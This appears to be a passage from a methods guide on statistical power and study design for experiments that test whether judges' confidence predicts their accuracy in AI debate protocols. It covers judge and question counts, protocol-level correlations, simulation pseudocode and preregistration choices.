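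Tracking which rater gave which rating also increases the number of raters needed per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for one set of toxicity ratings rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for raters behaving consistently across items.

Researchers also have to choose between having many judges assess a few debates each and having a few judges assess many. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, drew subsets with the same total number of trials from eight large reaction-time datasets. Using more people with fewer trials each gave higher power for 14 of 19 effects, about the same for four, and lower power for one. The exceptions depended on practice. One effect was barely present in people's first two trials and took 10 to 20 to reach full size. Judges' confidence could also change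 with practice, since they may need several debates to learn to recognize a weak argument. A study of experienced judges should therefore give every judge the same training and leave the training debates out of the test.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* quotes a recommendation by Hillis and Schartz that studies in which several radiologists read the same scans use at least four readers, and preferably more, when the conclusions should apply to new readers and new cases. Debate judges probably differ from one another more than trained radiologists do, so four is a bare minimum for them.

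### How many protocols

At the protocol level, each protocol supplies one point however many judgments it has. A correlation based on P points is significant at the two-sided 5% level if it exceeds

t / √(t² + P − 2),

where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with P − 2 degrees of freedom. For four protocols, t is 4.30 and the correlation must exceed 0.95. If the true correlation were 0.8, a study with four protocols would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

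Fisher's formula shows how many protocols would give 80% power, although it is approximate for such small numbers:

| True correlation across protocols | Protocols for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 7 |

These figures assume that researchers know each protocol's accuracy and average score exactly. Suppose instead that true accuracy varies across protocols with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that each estimate has an independent error of 3 points. The expected correlation falls from 0.8 to

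0.8 × √[5² / (5² + 3²)] = 0.69,

and the number of protocols rises from 10 to 15. If true accuracy varied by only 3 points, it would take 23. Errors in the average proxy scores would raise these numbers further.

Close variants of debate may differ by even less than that. Before their main experiment, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller ones with different debater models, prompts and word limits. In all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, judges who read the debates without taking part had an accuracy between 86% and 92%. With 100 independent verdicts per variant, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a range that wide. The experiments also used different questions, so it is impossible to separate the effect of a variant from that of its questions.

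Ten protocols with 400 human judgments each would take 4,000 judgments. That is possible but expensive. Khan and colleagues' whole project collected 6,476 judgments and took more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. A protocol-level study with AI judges would be cheaper, but its result would apply only to AI judges.

Using the same judgments to calculate both the average score and the accuracy can also inflate the correlation across protocols. If confident verdicts are more often right within a protocol, a lucky sample of judgments will raise both averages, which pushes the measured correlation upwards even if the true correlation is zero. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the questions at random, then estimating average scores from one half and accuracy from the other.

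### A simulation recipe

Simulation can account for questions, judges, coarse ratings and a planned adjustment together, which is hard to do with formulas. Researchers invent a population with a known relationship between the proxy and judge accuracy, draw many studies from it, and count how often the planned analysis detects that relationship. The procedure below covers one protocol and crosses questions with judges, so each judge answers several questions and each question goes to several judges.

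```
choose the numbers of questions and judges, and m judges per question
choose a, b1, b2 and the standard deviation of every random draw

repeat 1,000 times:
    for each question i, draw
        g[i] = how high confidence tends to be on this question
        u[i] = how easy it is, beyond what g[i] predicts
        w[i] = how far its confidence effect departs from the average
    for each judge j, draw
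        h[j] = the judge's usual level of confidence
        v[j] = the judge's skill
    assign m judges to each question, as in the real study
    for each judge j assigned to question i:
        draw d = how far this rating departs from g[i] + h[j]
        score = g[i] + h[j] + d, rounded to the real rating scale
        logodds = a + b1*g[i] + (b2 + w[i])*d + u[i] + v[j]
        correct = 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(-logodds)), else 0
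    run the planned analysis on the scores and the correct column
    record whether its 95% interval excludes "no relationship"

power = share of the 1,000 studies whose interval excludes it
```

The random draws come from normal distributions centred on zero, and researchers add a constant to the scores to match the real rating scale. As in the earlier mixed model, b1 compares questions and b2 compares judges of the same question. The draw w[i] lets confidence mislead on some questions, a problem Koriat found that the simulation would otherwise leave out.

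A pilot study can supply starting values for the settings. Researchers then generate one very large dataset and adjust the settings until judge accuracy, the intraclass correlation and the AUROC match their target values. For a proxy other than confidence, they replace the line that computes the score. For example, an agreement score is computed from the simulated verdicts of the other judges.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to about ±2.5 percentage points. Researchers should also run the simulation with b1 and b2 set to zero, keeping all the other variation. The analysis should then report a relationship in about 5% of the simulated studies. A much higher share means the analysis underestimates the uncertainty, perhaps because it treats judgments on the same question as independent.

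*Power Analyses*, a workshop tutorial for the statistical language R, works through simulations with crossed participants and items, including models for yes-or-no outcomes. It also points to the R packages simr and faux. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes a program for calculating sample sizes in radiology studies with several readers and many cases, a design that closely resembles a debate study.

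### One budget split two ways

Suppose a laboratory can collect 600 human judgments from 20 judges, 30 each. It could give all 20 judges the same 30 questions, or it could divide them into four groups of five and give each group its own 30 questions. The second design covers 120 questions, with five judges each, without giving any judge extra work. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of split when each response takes a lot of effort, as judging a debate does.

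The illustrative powers below come from the formulas in this section and the earlier formula for the within-question AUROC, not from running the simulation. They assume that judges are right 80% of the time and that ρ is 0.3, and they ignore differences between judges, so the real values would be lower.

| What the study tries to detect | 120 questions, 5 judges each | 30 questions, 20 judges each |
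|---|---|---|
| One score per question, correlation of 0.3 with the question's accuracy | 78% | 33% |
| Individual confidence, pooled AUROC of 0.60 | 86% | 64% |
| Individual confidence, within-question AUROC of 0.60 on every question | 64% | 77% |
| The same, but averaging 0.60 because a fifth of questions are misleading | 57% | 54% |

Using more questions is much better in the first two rows. In the third row, using more judges per question is better, because a within-question test compares judges with one another. Twenty judges on one question form many more pairs of a correct and an incorrect verdict than five judges on each of four questions. But this advantage holds only if confidence predicts accuracy equally well on every question. If it predicts accuracy on most questions and fails on the rest, 30 questions give a poor estimate of how common the failures are, and most of the advantage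 disappears.

A laboratory rarely knows in advance which of the last two rows describes its questions, so the design with 120 questions is the safer choice. It is still too small for a within-question test. With five judges per question, that test would need about 175 questions for 80% power if the relationship were uniform and 205 if a fifth of the questions were misleading, or roughly 900 to 1,000 judgments in total.

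### What to fix before collecting data

Power calculations assume a single test that researchers chose in advance. If they try several proxies, thresholds and adjustments and then report the best result, the 5% error rate no longer holds. They should record and date the following choices before the first real judgment.

The plan specifies one primary proxy and exactly how to score it, including the rating scale, any threshold and how to handle missing ratings. It also specifies the level of the test, because "confidence predicts accuracy" could refer to a pooled AUROC, a within-question AUROC or a correlation across protocols, and the same data could support one of these claims and contradict another.

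The plan should also include how researchers will adjust for difficulty, where the difficulty measure comes from, and how questions will be weighted. Mixed models with many random effects sometimes fail to produce an estimate. In that case, Judd and colleagues suggest dropping the complex interactions that are least likely to exist. Researchers should list in the plan the order in which they would drop them, because otherwise they could keep simplifying the model until it gave the result they wanted.

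Rules for excluding judges must work without the answer key. For example, a rule could remove judges who finish a long debate in under a minute. If researchers expect to exclude a quarter of their recruits, they must recruit about 670 people to end up with 500. The plan should also fix when data collection stops. Researchers who test their data at five evenly spaced points, and stop as soon as the result is significant, will find a significant relationship for a useless proxy about 14% of the time.

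If the study tests several proxies, it needs a correction for multiple comparisons, such as the Holm-Bonferroni method, which Carro and colleagues used to compare protocols. With four proxies, researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next smallest with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stop at the first that fails. If the p-values were 0.004, 0.018, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first proxy would pass, because 0.018 is above 0.0167. To keep 80% power for a proxy that must pass the strictest threshold, researchers need 42% more judgments. Naming one proxy as primary and treating the others as exploratory avoids this increase.

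Finally, the plan should say how to interpret a non-significant result. Carro and colleagues compared judges who began with low and high confidence. The low-confidence group's accuracy rose by 3.8 to 4.6 points more after debate, depending on the cut-off, but no p-value was below 0.15. They called the evidence inconclusive at that sample size, which is more accurate than saying that initial confidence makes no difference.

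A laboratory can make the same distinction by comparing the interval with its smallest useful AUROC, here 0.60:

| 95% interval for AUROC | Reading |
|---|---|
| 0.54 to 0.68 | The proxy is informative, but may fall short of 0.60 |
| 0.43 to 0.57 | The proxy is not useful for this purpose, because the interval rules out 0.60 |
| 0.48 to 0.62 | Inconclusive, because both no relationship and a useful one remain plausible |

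If the proxy is worthless, 409 independent judgments by judges who are right 80% of the time give an 80% chance that the confidence interval for its AUROC lies wholly below 0.60. The same number gives an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.60, so a study large enough to detect a useful proxy can usually rule out a useless one too. If the result is inconclusive, the most informative next step is a second study on new questions, with its size fixed in advance.
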